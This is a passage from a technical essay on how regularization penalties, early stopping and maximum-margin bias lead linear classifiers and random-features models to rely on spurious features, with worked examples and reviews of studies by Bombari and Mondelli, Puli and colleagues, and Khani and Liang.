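Word frequency may explain why C = 0.01 gave the lowest accuracy on all three edited test sets. Suppose an editor adds the rare positive word from the table to a text with a common spurious word that is just as strongly associated with the negative class. With the default C = 1 and 10,000 training documents, the output is about 0.6, so the prediction is correct. At C = 0.1, the output is about −0.8, so the prediction is wrong. At C = 0.01, the core word has less than a fifth of the spurious word's weight.

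This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on an artificial example in which each word is fitted alone. But it fits the finding that classifiers with C = 0.01 responded less to the words that people had changed. It may also help explain why the Kindle classifier lost more accuracy than the IMDB-L classifier despite having a smaller λ. In the equation for a single word, only the ratio λ/p matters, and a given word occurs in a much smaller share of single sentences, like those in Kindle, than of whole reviews. However, the IMDB-S classifier was also trained on single sentences, with nearly the same λ as Kindle (0.012 against 0.010), and lost only half as much accuracy, so text length cannot be the whole explanation.

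Wang and Culotta have published their code and data, so anyone could easily test the hypothesis by retraining the classifier at each C and comparing the weights of common and rare words. The hypothesis would be wrong if rare core words did not lose a larger share of their weights than common spurious words as C falls from 1 to 0.01.

### L1 penalties and early stopping

Two other standard regularizers behave similarly when they are strong. The first is the L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero but does not necessarily remove spurious words altogether.

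*Strong Rules for Discarding Predictors in Lasso-type Problems* (Tibshirani, Bien and colleagues, 2010) gives the condition for a word to get a non-zero weight in logistic regression with an L1 penalty. When all the weights are zero, a small change in a word's weight can reduce the average loss at a rate equal to the size of the word's covariance with the label, while the L1 penalty increases the objective at a constant rate λ. The weight therefore stays at zero unless the size of the covariance exceeds λ. As λ decreases from a high value, the first word to get a non-zero weight is the one with the largest covariance, which also has the largest weight under a very strong L2 penalty.

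In the two-word example, the spurious word would get a non-zero weight once λ fell below 0.04, and the core word only once λ fell below 0.0025. Between these values, a classifier would use the spurious word and ignore the core word. Larsson and Wallin saw a similar effect in simulations of linear regression with the L1 penalty. They gave 20 features a true weight of 1 but made some much more unbalanced than others. Without rescaling, the most unbalanced feature, which had the same value in 99 per cent of observations, consistently got an estimated weight of zero.

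As λ falls further, the words already in the classifier change the residuals, so the order in which new words enter no longer depends only on their original covariances, but those covariances are still a good guide. Tibshirani and colleagues propose a shortcut that discards every feature whose covariance with the label is less than 2λ minus the largest covariance of any feature. When they tried it on newsgroup posts, with 0/1 features for three-word sequences, it never discarded a feature that the full fit would have used.

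The second method is early stopping, which means ending training before the loss reaches its minimum. Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. At the start, every predicted probability is one half, so after one step of size η the weights are

wⱼ = η × (1/n) Σ xᵢⱼ(tᵢ − ½)

This is the same vector as in the strong-penalty limit, with η in place of 1/λ. Stopping after one step therefore gives the same predictions as an extremely strong L2 penalty, if neither classifier has an intercept.

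For longer training, early stopping and ridge regression give similar but not identical results. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare them for linear regression, matching a training time of T (the step size times the number of steps) with a penalty of λ = 1/T. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance s, ridge regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of the least-squares fit, and early stopping keeps 1 − exp(−Ts). Both shares are smallest where the variance is small, so both methods shrink the weights of rare features the most. Ali and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of the matching ridge weights.

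For logistic regression, Wu and colleagues prove that with the same matching, the two weight vectors are never more than 45 degrees apart. This guarantee is loose, because classifiers 45 degrees apart can disagree about many documents. In the two-word example, the difference is modest. Training for a time of T = 100 in very small steps, which corresponds to λ = 0.01, gives weights of 1.64 for the spurious word and 0.24 for the core word, a ratio of 7.0, compared with 5.6 for the L2 penalty.

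## How shrinkage moves weight from core to correlated spurious features

In the two-word example, the penalty favoured the spurious word because it was twenty times as common as the core word. A penalty can also shift weight to a spurious feature that is no more common than the core feature, as long as the two are correlated. This happens because the penalty has the largest effect on the differences in the data that distinguish the two features.

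### Shrinkage along directions of the data

The effect is easiest to calculate for ridge regression. Suppose that example i has inputs xᵢ and a numerical label gᵢ, all with an average of zero. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize

(1/n) Σ (gᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

When features are correlated, the penalty does not act on each of them separately. It acts on the principal components of the data, which are combinations of features that are uncorrelated with one another. The first component is the direction in which the data vary most, the second is the direction in which they vary most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. As *Ridge Regularization* (2020) sets out, the penalty shrinks the fit more and more along successive components. As in the comparison with early stopping, the share of the least-squares fit that remains along a component with variance v is

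v/(v + λ)

Ridge regression with λ = 0.1 keeps 95 per cent of the fit along a component with variance 1.9, but only 50 per cent along one with variance 0.1.

### Two correlated features

Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature each have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The label equals the core feature, so the correct weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one.

The first principal component is the sum of the two features (divided by √2 to give it unit length), which has a variance of 1.9. The second is their difference, also divided by √2, which has a variance of only 0.1 because the features nearly always move together. The correct weights contain equal amounts of both:

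(1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½)

With λ = 0.1, the penalty reduces the first part to (0.475, 0.475) and the second to (0.25, −0.25). Adding them gives weights of (0.725, 0.225). The spurious feature now has a positive weight, because the −½ that should cancel its +½ has shrunk much more.

The table gives the weights for several values of λ, assuming unlimited training data. The class is the sign of the label, and the last two columns give the percentage of predictions with the wrong sign when the features are normally distributed. One column is for new data with the same correlation of 0.9, and the other is for data with a correlation of −0.9.

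| λ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Relative reliance | Errors, correlation 0.9 | Errors, correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.952 | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.310 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.756 | 6.2 | 25.5 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.883 | 6.7 | 34.4 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 35.6 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 increases the error rate by less than 3 percentage points on ordinary data but by almost 20 points when the correlation reverses, so a developer who saw only ordinary data would have little warning of the larger increase.

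For a correlation of ρ, relative reliance on the spurious feature is

ρλ/(λ + 1 − ρ²)

1 − ρ² is the share of the spurious feature's variance that the core feature does not explain. Relative reliance reaches half its limit when λ equals this share, which is 0.75 for a correlation of 0.5, 0.19 for 0.9 and 0.02 for 0.99. The more correlated the two features are, the weaker the penalty needed to move weight from the core feature to the spurious one.

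The limit is ρ because a very strong penalty makes the weights proportional to the features' covariances with the label, which are 1 and 0.9 here. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), a paper on linear classifiers trained on the internal activations of language models, uses this limit to address the concern that ridge regression simply favours the features that vary most. In the example, both features vary equally, and the spurious one gains weight only because it is correlated with the core one.

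### The grouping effect

Statisticians have long known that the L2 penalty gives similar weights to correlated features, and have often regarded this as an advantage. Zou and Hastie (2005) call this the grouping effect in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They were interested in gene activity data, where genes that share a biological pathway can be highly correlated. An L1 penalty tends to pick one gene from such a group and ignore the others, whereas a researcher would like to find the whole group. Zou and Hastie therefore proposed the elastic net, which combines the two penalties.

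"Regularization and Variable Selection via the Elastic Net" (Zou and Hastie, 2005) proves that any strictly convex penalty, such as the L2 penalty, gives identical features equal weights. For features that are not identical, it derives an upper limit on the difference between their weights. This limit is proportional to √(1 − ρ)/λ, so it falls as the correlation ρ or the penalty strength λ increases. The same results apply when one feature is core and the other is spurious, but equal weights are then undesirable because they make the classifier rely on the spurious feature.

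Zou and Hastie also show that ridge regression is equivalent to dividing every correlation between features by 1 + λ, solving the ordinary least-squares problem with these reduced correlations, and then dividing all the weights by 1 + λ. With λ = 1, a correlation of 0.9 becomes 0.45. The least-squares solution then attributes too little of the spurious feature's association with the label to the core feature, and too much to the spurious feature itself. The final division shrinks both weights by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the relative reliance on the two features.

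In slides on the same work, Zou and Hastie extend the limit to classifiers, including ones trained with logistic loss. For word indicators, a version of it follows directly from the condition at the optimum, by which a word's weight equals C times the sum of the residuals of the documents that contain it. Documents that contain both of two words contribute equally to both weights, and no residual is larger than 1 in size. The two weights therefore differ by at most

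C × (number of documents that contain exactly one of the two words)

Suppose that "free" and "boring" appeared together in 400 training sentences, and one appeared without the other in only 30. At C = 0.01, their weights could not differ by more than 0.3, even if those 30 sentences clearly showed that only "boring" matters. At C = 1, the limit would be 30, too high to have any effect.

### A measure of learned spurious correlation

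Real datasets have many features and a limited number of noisy examples. Bombari and Mondelli analyse ridge regression in this setting. Each of their inputs has a core part x and a spurious part s, with d numbers in each. In a photograph of a boat, for example, x could be the boat and s the blue background. The label is

g = x·θ* + noise

where θ* is a vector of length 1 and the noise has variance σ². The spurious part does not affect the label, but it is correlated with the core part.

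Bombari and Mondelli measure how much a model f has learned from the spurious part by replacing the core part of an input with one from an unrelated input, x̃. This is like putting a truck in front of the boat's background. They then calculate the covariance between the model's output and the original label:

K = Cov(f(x̃, s), g)

K is zero if the model ignores the background, and a positive K means the output still leans towards "boat" even though the boat is gone. In the two-feature example, K is 0.9 times the spurious weight, or about 0.20 at λ = 0.1.

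A high K guarantees some error when the core and spurious parts are independent. If the outputs and the true values both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error on such data is at least 2 − 2√(1 − K²), which is 0.4 for K = 0.6. This holds because the original label and the correct answer for the new input are independent, so no output can be highly correlated with both. The formula gives only a lower limit, and a model with a K of zero can still make large errors for other reasons.

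### No spurious correlation on average without a penalty

Bombari and Mondelli's Proposition 4.1 covers λ = 0 with at least 2d examples, enough for least squares to have a unique solution. The estimated weights are then θ*, with zeros for the spurious part, plus an error that comes only from label noise. Since the noise averages zero, so does K. If the number of examples also grows faster than the number of features, K is close to zero in almost every training set.

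This agrees with the weights of (1, 0) in the first row of the table. The model's reliance on the spurious feature therefore comes from the penalty rather than the data, even if the core and spurious features are highly correlated.

The result depends on the model having full access to the core features. Suppose the model in the two-feature example receives the core feature with added random noise of variance 0.25. Least squares with unlimited data then gives weights of 0.43 for the core feature and 0.51 for the spurious one, because the spurious feature helps recover information about the core feature that the noise obscures. Relative reliance is 1.18 without a penalty, and a penalty of λ = 1 lowers it to 0.95 rather than raising it.

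Review classifiers are probably closer to this second case. A bag of words misses sarcasm and much of the effect of word order, so words such as "free" can carry information about sentiment that the observed core words do not. A classifier trained without the penalty would therefore still put some weight on such words, even with unlimited data.

### How the penalty creates it

For λ > 0, Bombari and Mondelli assume normally distributed inputs and a number of examples proportional to the number of features. Their Theorem 1 states that K is then close, with high probability, to the value that ridge regression would give with unlimited data and a different penalty τ. This effective penalty is the solution of

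1 − λ/τ = (1/n) Σ vⱼ/(vⱼ + τ)

where the sum runs over the principal components and vⱼ is the variance along component j. The terms of the sum are the shrinkage factors from above, so the right-hand side is roughly the number of features that the model still uses freely, per training example. Because it is positive, τ is always larger than λ. For 400 independent pairs of features like the pair above and 2,000 examples, λ = 0.1 gives τ = 0.137. This raises K from 0.20 to 0.23, so a shortage of data acts like some additional penalty.

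Proposition 5.1 gives three upper limits on K, each of which matters in a different situation:

- K cannot exceed the strength of the association between the core and spurious parts, measured by the largest singular value of the matrix of covariances between them. If they are uncorrelated, there is nothing spurious to learn.
- K is at most V²/τ, where V is the largest variance along any direction of the inputs, so it approaches zero under a very strong penalty.
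- K is at most proportional to τ(V_s − u)/u, where V_s is the largest variance of the spurious part along any direction and u is the smallest variance that remains in it once the core part is known. This limit approaches zero as the penalty becomes weaker.

In the two-feature example, the correlation ρ is 0.9, so u is 1 − ρ² = 0.19 and the last limit is 4.3τ. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit would be 49τ. At τ = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, K is 0.039, just below the limit of 0.043.

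Bombari and Mondelli interpret V_s as the simplicity of the spurious feature. The pixels of a blue background tend to vary together, so most of their variance lies along a few directions. The penalty shrinks the fit only a little along these directions, so the classifier can easily use the background. A more varied pattern with the same total variance would spread that variance over many directions, and the penalty would shrink the fit more along each of them.

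K falls under a very strong penalty because the model's outputs shrink, not because the model has become more robust. K is a covariance, so halving all the outputs halves K. In the two-feature example, K peaks at 0.28 when λ is 0.44 and falls to 0.07 at λ = 10, while relative reliance rises from 0.63 to 0.88. Over this range, the penalty shrinks the core weight faster than the spurious weight. The fall in K would not benefit a classifier, because only the sign of its output matters.

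### Experiments on artificial data and images

Bombari and Mondelli tested the theory on three kinds of data, averaging over ten trials. The first was artificial, with normally distributed inputs, d = 400 and either 1,000 or 2,000 examples. As λ increased from a small value, K rose from near zero, peaked at about λ = 1, and then fell. Around λ = 0.1, K was rising while the test loss was still falling.

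They also trained linear regression to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones in Color-MNIST, a coloured version of a standard set of digit images. Most of the zeros were blue and most of the ones were red, with exceptions in about 7 per cent of the images. K again rose and then fell as λ increased, peaking at a λ of about 10. The theory does not strictly cover this case, because colour and shape occupy the same pixels instead of separate parts of the input.

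The third dataset consisted of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks. Bombari and Mondelli treated the central square of each photograph as the core part and the surrounding area as the spurious part. They kept λ at 1 and added increasing amounts of random noise to the surrounding area, which spread its variance over more directions. K fell as the noise increased, as the theory predicts when the spurious part is less simple.

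In these experiments, with λ fixed, simpler or more highly correlated spurious features increased K but lowered the loss on ordinary test data. Using the background lowers the loss as long as boats in the test data also tend to have blue backgrounds. When Bombari and Mondelli made the core and spurious parts independent, the loss rose along with K.

### Choosing λ on in-distribution data

Developers normally choose λ to minimize the in-distribution loss, and Proposition 5.3 describes how this choice affects K. If there are more examples than features, the loss falls at first as λ increases from zero, and it rises once λ is large enough. If the core features are also uncorrelated with one another and have unit variance, K rises at least until λ reaches some value λ_K. With enough examples per feature, the λ that minimizes the loss is no larger than λ_K, so the chosen model has learned some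 spurious correlation, and a slightly stronger penalty would increase it. In a summary for non-specialists, Bombari and Mondelli say there is sometimes a trade-off between accuracy and reliance on misleading patterns.

"Enough examples" can mean a lot of data. For pairs of features with a correlation of 0.9 and a noise variance of 0.25, the formula requires more than 1,000 examples per feature, whereas the IMDB data has fewer reviews than words. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, and the artificial data showed the same pattern with only 2.5 examples per feature.

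Making the penalty weaker than the tuned one does not necessarily improve predictions out of distribution, because the penalty also reduces errors due to noise, which affect predictions on every kind of data. We can check this for the 400 pairs of features, with 2,000 examples and a noise variance of 0.25, using Bombari and Mondelli's formulas and the description of ridge weights they are based on. The losses in the table are mean squared errors, excluding the unavoidable noise in the labels.

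| λ | Loss, in distribution | Loss, core and spurious parts independent | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.877 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.134 | 0.620 | 0.058 |
| 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.323 | 0.230 |
| 1 | 0.216 | 0.521 | 0.244 |

Without a penalty, the model's spurious weights average zero but vary widely from one training set to the next, so its loss is higher than with λ = 0.01 or λ = 0.1 in both columns. Its loss is the highest of all when the core and spurious parts are independent. The best λ is 0.1 for both kinds of test data, and it would still be 0.1 if the correlation in the test data were −0.9. This exact agreement is specific to this example, in which the correct weights contain equal amounts of the sum and the difference. The same penalty is therefore best along every direction, and changing the test data only changes how much each direction contributes to the loss.

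The best penalty generally differs between test distributions. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) derives conditions that determine the sign of the best λ for a shifted test distribution. A negative λ enlarges the fit along low-variance directions instead of shrinking it. Proposition 5.3 alone is therefore weak evidence that reducing the penalty below its tuned value would help on edited reviews.

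More data would help in this example. With 20,000 examples instead of 2,000, the best λ falls to 0.01 and K to 0.04, since there is less noise for the penalty to suppress. But if the model observed the core features incompletely, the spurious features would keep some of their weight even with unlimited data.

### Large models that behave as if penalized

Setting λ to zero does not always remove a penalty's effect. When Bombari and Mondelli trained a two-layer neural network on Color-MNIST and CIFAR-10, K stayed well above zero even with almost no penalty, unlike in linear regression.

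Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a random-features model, which is simpler to analyse than a neural network. The model multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of random numbers, applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to each of the p resulting numbers, and trains only the weights that combine them into an output. They take p to be much larger than the number of examples, so the model can fit every training label exactly, including the noise.

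Their Theorem 2 states that on new inputs, such a model gives nearly the same outputs as ridge regression on the original features. When the model has no penalty of its own, the equivalent ridge penalty is

λ̃ = (2d/n) × (variance of the nonlinear part)/(variance of the linear part)

We can split the nonlinear function into the straight line that fits it best and a remainder. The linear part preserves the similarities between inputs that ordinary linear regression uses. For inputs with many dimensions, the remainder looks almost unrelated from one example to the next. It therefore adds a nearly constant amount to the diagonal of the matrix of similarities between training examples and almost nothing elsewhere, much as a ridge penalty does. The remainder lets the model fit whatever the shrunken linear part leaves unexplained in the training labels, but it contributes almost nothing to predictions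 on new inputs.

Bombari and Mondelli compared two nonlinear functions on artificial data with d = 400, n = 2,000 and p = 20,000. For tanh, the equivalent penalty was about 0.05, and K was clearly positive at λ = 0. For a function much closer to linear, the equivalent penalty was about 0.005, and K was near zero. Both models had the same number of weights, so model size alone does not create the spurious correlation.

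At λ = 0, such a model can fit the training labels exactly with infinitely many sets of weights. Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the set with the smallest sum of squares, so training favours small weights even without a penalty.

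## Why the smallest weights can favour the spurious feature

If some set of weights classifies every training document correctly, logistic regression favours small weights even without a penalty, as do the large models in Bombari and Mondelli's analysis. On such data, a very weak penalty and no penalty lead to the same classifier. That classifier can rely heavily on a spurious feature with large values, because even a small weight on such a feature can change the output a lot.

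### The maximum-margin limit

Data are linearly separable if some linear classifier can label every training document correctly. The IMDB data very probably are linearly separable. If no review's vector is a weighted sum of the others, then for any labels, even random ones, some weights classify every review correctly.

Many sets of weights then classify every document correctly. The maximum-margin classifier is the one that minimizes

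‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every document i

The nearest document lies at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary between the classes, so the smallest weights give the widest gap.

A weak penalty leads to this classifier because of the shape of the logistic loss. As λ falls, the weights and all the margins grow. The loss at a large margin m is about exp(−m), so a document with a margin of 10 adds about 22,000 times as much loss as one with a margin of 20. Nearly all the loss then comes from the documents with the smallest margin, so for weights of a given length, the loss is lowest when that margin is as large as possible.

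Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, credit Rosset and colleagues with proving this limit for λ approaching zero. They prove that gradient descent without any penalty has the same limit. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the maximum-margin solution and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The first term eventually dominates, but slowly. The error in the direction of the weights shrinks like 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

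In Wang and Culotta's sweep, accuracy on the edited IMDB-L reviews was slightly lower at C = 100 than at C = 10, so there is little reason to expect it to improve closer to this limit.

The result depends on the training method. Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, can maximize a margin measured against the largest weight instead of the sum of the squared weights. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), the margin Adam maximizes depends on how the step size changes over time and on a small constant in Adam's formula.

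### Large features need only small weights

To change the output by 1, a feature with a value of 1 needs a weight of 1, and a feature with a value of 10 needs a weight of 0.1. The squared weights are 1 and 0.01, so the L2 penalty for using the larger feature is a hundredth of the penalty for using the smaller one.

Suppose a core feature always equals a times the label and a spurious feature always equals b times the label. Any weights w_c and w_s with a·w_c + b·w_s = 1 give every example a margin of 1, and the smallest such weights are proportional to (a, b). The two features then contribute to the output in the ratio a² to b². With a = 1 and b = 10, the spurious feature contributes 99 per cent of the output, even though the core feature predicts the label equally well.

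*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves this rule for any number of spurious features. If all of them reverse, the classifier is still right only if a² exceeds the sum of their squared scales. For example, if the core feature has a scale of 1 and two spurious features each have a scale of 0.8, the classifier is wrong when both spurious features reverse but right when only one does.

Scale has no such effect if the data are not separable, the training set is unlimited and there is no penalty. Alavi shows that each feature's contribution is then the logarithm of its odds of agreeing with the label, if the features are independent within each class. A core feature that agrees 99 per cent of the time contributes 4.6, and a spurious one that agrees 90 per cent of the time contributes 2.2, whatever their scales.

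### Scale in text

All word indicators have a scale of 1, but other common encodings give words different scales:

- Word counts give a larger value to a word that a document repeats. A review that mentions "movie" five times gets five times the word's weight.
- Tf-idf multiplies each count by a number that is larger for rarer words, often the logarithm of the number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. This number is 2.3 for a word in a tenth of the documents and 5.3 for a word in one document out of 200.
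- Length normalization divides each document's vector by its length. An indicator becomes 0.32 in a sentence of 10 different words and 0.06 in a review of 250.

Tf-idf partly offsets the advantage that common words have under a strong penalty. In the earlier two-word example, it would lower the limiting relative reliance from 16 to about 3.

Several indicators can also act together like one feature with a larger scale. If ten spurious words always occur together, each needs a weight of only 0.1 to change the output by 1. The squared weights then add up to 0.1, the same as for a single feature with a scale of √10 (about 3.2). The vocabulary of a film genre may work a little like this, although real words rarely occur together so consistently.

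### A redundant feature still gets weight

A spurious feature can lower the norm of the weights needed to fit the training data, even if it adds no information and has an ordinary scale. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this for linear regression, using the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. In its simplest example, the label is 2z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are the core features, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training point has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the label is 2.

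Without the spurious feature s, the smallest solution gives z₁ a weight of 2, so the sum of squared weights is 4. With s, z₁ and s each get a weight of 1, and the sum is 2. The model uses s because splitting the weight between two features makes the sum of squares smaller.

In general, let θ hold the true weights of the core features and β the weights that produce s from them. The spurious feature's weight is

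θ·Πβ/(1 + β·Πβ)

where Π keeps only the directions in which the training data vary. The weight need not vanish with more data. Even if the training data cover every direction, so that Π has no effect, α = 1 gives a weight of 4/3. Predictions are then perfect as long as s keeps its relation to the core features, but wrong if someone changes s alone.

Relying on the spurious feature does not always make predictions worse. In the one-example case, s gives the model an implicit weight of α on z₂, which was not observed in training. The true weight is 2, and a model without s would give z₂ a weight of 0, so s improves predictions on new data if α is between 0 and 4 and s keeps the same relation to the core features. Removing one of several spurious features can also shift weight to the others. If two spurious features both equal 1 in the training example, each gets a weight of 2/3, and dropping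 one raises the other's weight to 1.

Khani and Liang also tested a linear classifier for toxic comments, using logistic regression on tf-idf features. They treated 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Chinese", as spurious and trained on 500 labelled comments. Accuracy was 90.1 per cent, but fell to 74.9 per cent when a comment counted as correct only if the prediction was right for every possible value of the identity term. Replacing the terms with a neutral token before training lowered ordinary accuracy to 89.0 per cent. Redundancy may not be the only reason for this reliance, because some of the labels were biased. For example, annotators had marked "username is gay" as toxic.

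### Exceptions and memorization

So far, the spurious feature has always agreed with the label in training. A single exception can change the result completely. With a core feature of scale 1 and a spurious feature of scale 10, the weights must satisfy w_c + 10w_s ≥ 1 for the examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label, and w_c − 10w_s ≥ 1 for the exception. Adding these inequalities gives w_c ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is a core weight of 1 and a spurious weight of 0.

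But real data have many other features, which a classifier can use to memorize the exceptions. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) reports that the norm needed to fit a dataset without the spurious feature grows with the number of examples. A classifier that uses the spurious feature for the majority has only the exceptions left to fit, which requires a much smaller norm.

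Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, study a case where the core feature is perfect. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is

x = (Bz, y, δ)

The first entry is the shortcut, z scaled by B, where z equals the label y with probability 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing. The second entry is the core feature, which equals y. The remaining d − 2 entries, δ, are noise drawn from a standard normal distribution.

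With B = 10, d = 300 and 1,000 training examples, their linear classifier reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training data but less than 40 per cent on the test data. It was about 90 per cent accurate on test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30 per cent accurate where it disagreed. A classifier that used only the core feature would have made no errors. Test accuracy was still below 50 per cent after 50,000 passes through the training data, when the training loss was about 10⁻⁹.

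### The theorem and its conditions

Puli and colleagues explain the failure by the maximum-margin limit. Their Theorem 1 says that the shortcut has more influence than the core feature in the maximum-margin classifier, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), if n is large enough and the following hold for a training set with k exceptions:

- k is less than n/10
- d ≥ C₁k log(3n)
- B > C₂√(d/k)

The proof constructs a classifier with small weights that ignores the core feature. It gives the spurious feature a weight of slightly more than 1/B, which puts the majority on the correct side. Its weights on the noise features are the sum of the exceptions' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, scaled by a number γ. An exception's own noise has a squared length of about d, so these weights raise its margin by about γd. For other examples, the change is random and about γ√(kd) in size. The exceptions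 need an increase of about 2, half to cancel the effect of the spurious feature and half to reach a margin of 1, so γ is about 2/d. The squared norm of all the weights is then about 4k/d + 1/B². The proof shows that any classifier relying at least as much on the core feature as on the spurious one has a larger squared norm, roughly 10k/d or above when d is much larger than k.

The theorem shows that the effect can occur, but its constants are too far from practical for it to cover the experiment. The values in the proof give C₂ ≈ 0.69 and C₁ ≈ 5.6 million, so a single exception among 1,000 examples would require about 45 million features. A corollary extends the result to data with fewer features than examples, but with these constants it requires more than 100 million examples.

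We can estimate the maximum-margin classifier for the experiment in another way. Let u and s be the influence of the core feature and the shortcut (weight times scale), and r the length of the noise weights. For large random datasets, Gordon's comparison inequality implies that every margin can reach 1 roughly when

average of max(0, 1 − m − rh)² ≤ r²(d − 2)/n

where h is a standard normal number and m is u + s for 90 per cent of examples and u − s for the rest. The table gives the values that minimize the cost u² + s²/100 + r² under this condition for 1,000 examples, with the resulting accuracy when the shortcut agrees with only 10 per cent of labels.

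| Features | Core influence | Shortcut influence | Test accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 100 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 86 |
| 800 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 51 |
| 2,000 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 19 |

With more noise features, a classifier can memorize the exceptions to the shortcut using smaller weights, so it relies more on the shortcut. But at 300 features the estimated accuracy is nearly perfect, whereas Puli and colleagues measured less than 40 per cent. The L2 maximum-margin limit therefore probably does not explain that run.

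Gradient descent approaches the limit slowly, so the classifier may still have been far from it. By the same approximation, the shortcut and about 256 noise features are enough to fit 1,000 examples without the core feature. Training with 300 features can therefore reach a very low loss before it makes much use of the core feature, while training with 200 cannot. This fits another of their runs, in which a classifier with 200 features reached 100 per cent test accuracy while still giving the shortcut some weight. The optimizer may also matter. If it limits the largest weight rather than the sum of squares, as Adam can, it can spread small weights over hundreds of noise features without increasing the quantity it limits.

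### Adding an L2 penalty

Puli and colleagues also added weight decay to their linear classifier, using the AdamW optimizer and 800 features instead of 300. At a coefficient of 10⁻⁸, test accuracy was about 50 per cent, higher than without the penalty. Smaller coefficients made little difference, and larger ones gave lower accuracy than no penalty. The 50 per cent accuracy is close to the 51 per cent estimated for the maximum-margin classifier with 800 features. This could be a coincidence, since AdamW does not exactly minimize an L2-penalized loss.

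They suggest that a heavy penalty increases reliance on the shortcut because, for a fixed norm, the shortcut and noise reduce the loss more than the core feature does. We can check the part about the shortcut by leaving out the noise and assuming unlimited data. The core feature then always equals the label, and the shortcut has a scale of 10 and agrees with 90 per cent of labels. Minimizing the penalized logistic loss gives a relative reliance on the shortcut of 0.23 at λ = 0.001, 0.40 at λ = 0.01, 1.3 at λ = 0.1 and 10 at λ = 1, and this approaches 80 as λ grows. Once λ exceeds about 0.07, the shortcut outweighs the core feature, and the classifier misclassifies every example whose shortcut disagrees with its label.

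As λ approaches zero in this example, relative reliance also approaches zero, because the model has no noise features with which to memorize the exceptions. When there are many noise features, as in the last rows of the table, the shortcut has more influence than the core feature even under the weakest penalty.

### Making all margins equal

A classifier that uses only a perfect core feature gives every example the same margin. One that also uses the shortcut gives the majority larger margins than the exceptions, unless noise makes up the difference. Puli and colleagues therefore propose losses that push all margins towards one value, which they call margin control. The simplest adds a penalty on the classifier's output to the logistic loss of each example:

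log(1 + exp(−m)) + λm²

where m is the margin. The loss falls until the margin reaches a certain value and then rises. For λ = 0.1, that value is about 1.2.

This penalty applies to outputs, whereas the L2 penalty applies to weights. An output of ten incurs the same penalty whether it comes from a small weight on a large feature or a large weight on a small one, so the spurious feature's scale no longer gives it an advantage.

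They prove in Theorem 2 that if there are fewer features than examples, a linear classifier with the same positive margin on every example uses only the core feature, with probability 1. There are too few noise features to make the margins exactly equal. On the artificial data with 300 features, margin control reached 100 per cent test accuracy within 5,000 passes, while ordinary training was still no better than chance after 100,000. Margin control also improved worst-group accuracy in neural networks trained on photographs and online comments.

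When there are more features than examples, as in the IMDB data, many classifiers can give equal margins, and some of them use spurious words. If training selects the classifier with the smallest weights, features with large scales regain their advantage.

### Shortcuts without margin maximization

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that margin maximization is not the only cause of reliance on shortcuts. They analyse linear networks trained with squared loss, which penalizes outputs above the target as well as below it and so does not reward ever larger margins. Their training examples form clusters, and most of the examples share the shortcut. For a linear network, the top eigenfunctions in the title are projections onto the directions in which the inputs are largest on average. Large clusters determine these directions, and the network learns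 them first.

Large clusters also keep more influence after training. Suppose that the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, and that examples vary around them with variance σ² in each direction. A cluster that contains a share π of the data then gets a weight of size

π/(π + σ²)

With σ² = 0.1, a cluster with 45 per cent of the examples gets a weight of 0.82, and a cluster with 5 per cent gets 0.33. If σ² is close to zero, all the weights are close to 1 and the imbalance has almost no effect.

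This is the same formula as the shrinkage factor in ridge regression, with the variance σ² in place of λ. Random variation in the inputs adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix that least squares inverts, just as a ridge penalty does. So the classifier relies most on the directions with the most examples, even with unlimited data and no penalty.

Lim and colleagues also show that margin control cannot remove this bias. When the penalty on outputs is very strong, all the outputs are small and the logistic loss is nearly a straight line. Adding the squared penalty then makes it equivalent to a squared loss with a small target. The classifier therefore makes the same decisions as one trained with ordinary squared loss, and shares any reliance on the shortcut. When Lim and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network on four clusters in two dimensions, its decision boundary moved to the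 one that squared loss produced as they increased the penalty on outputs.

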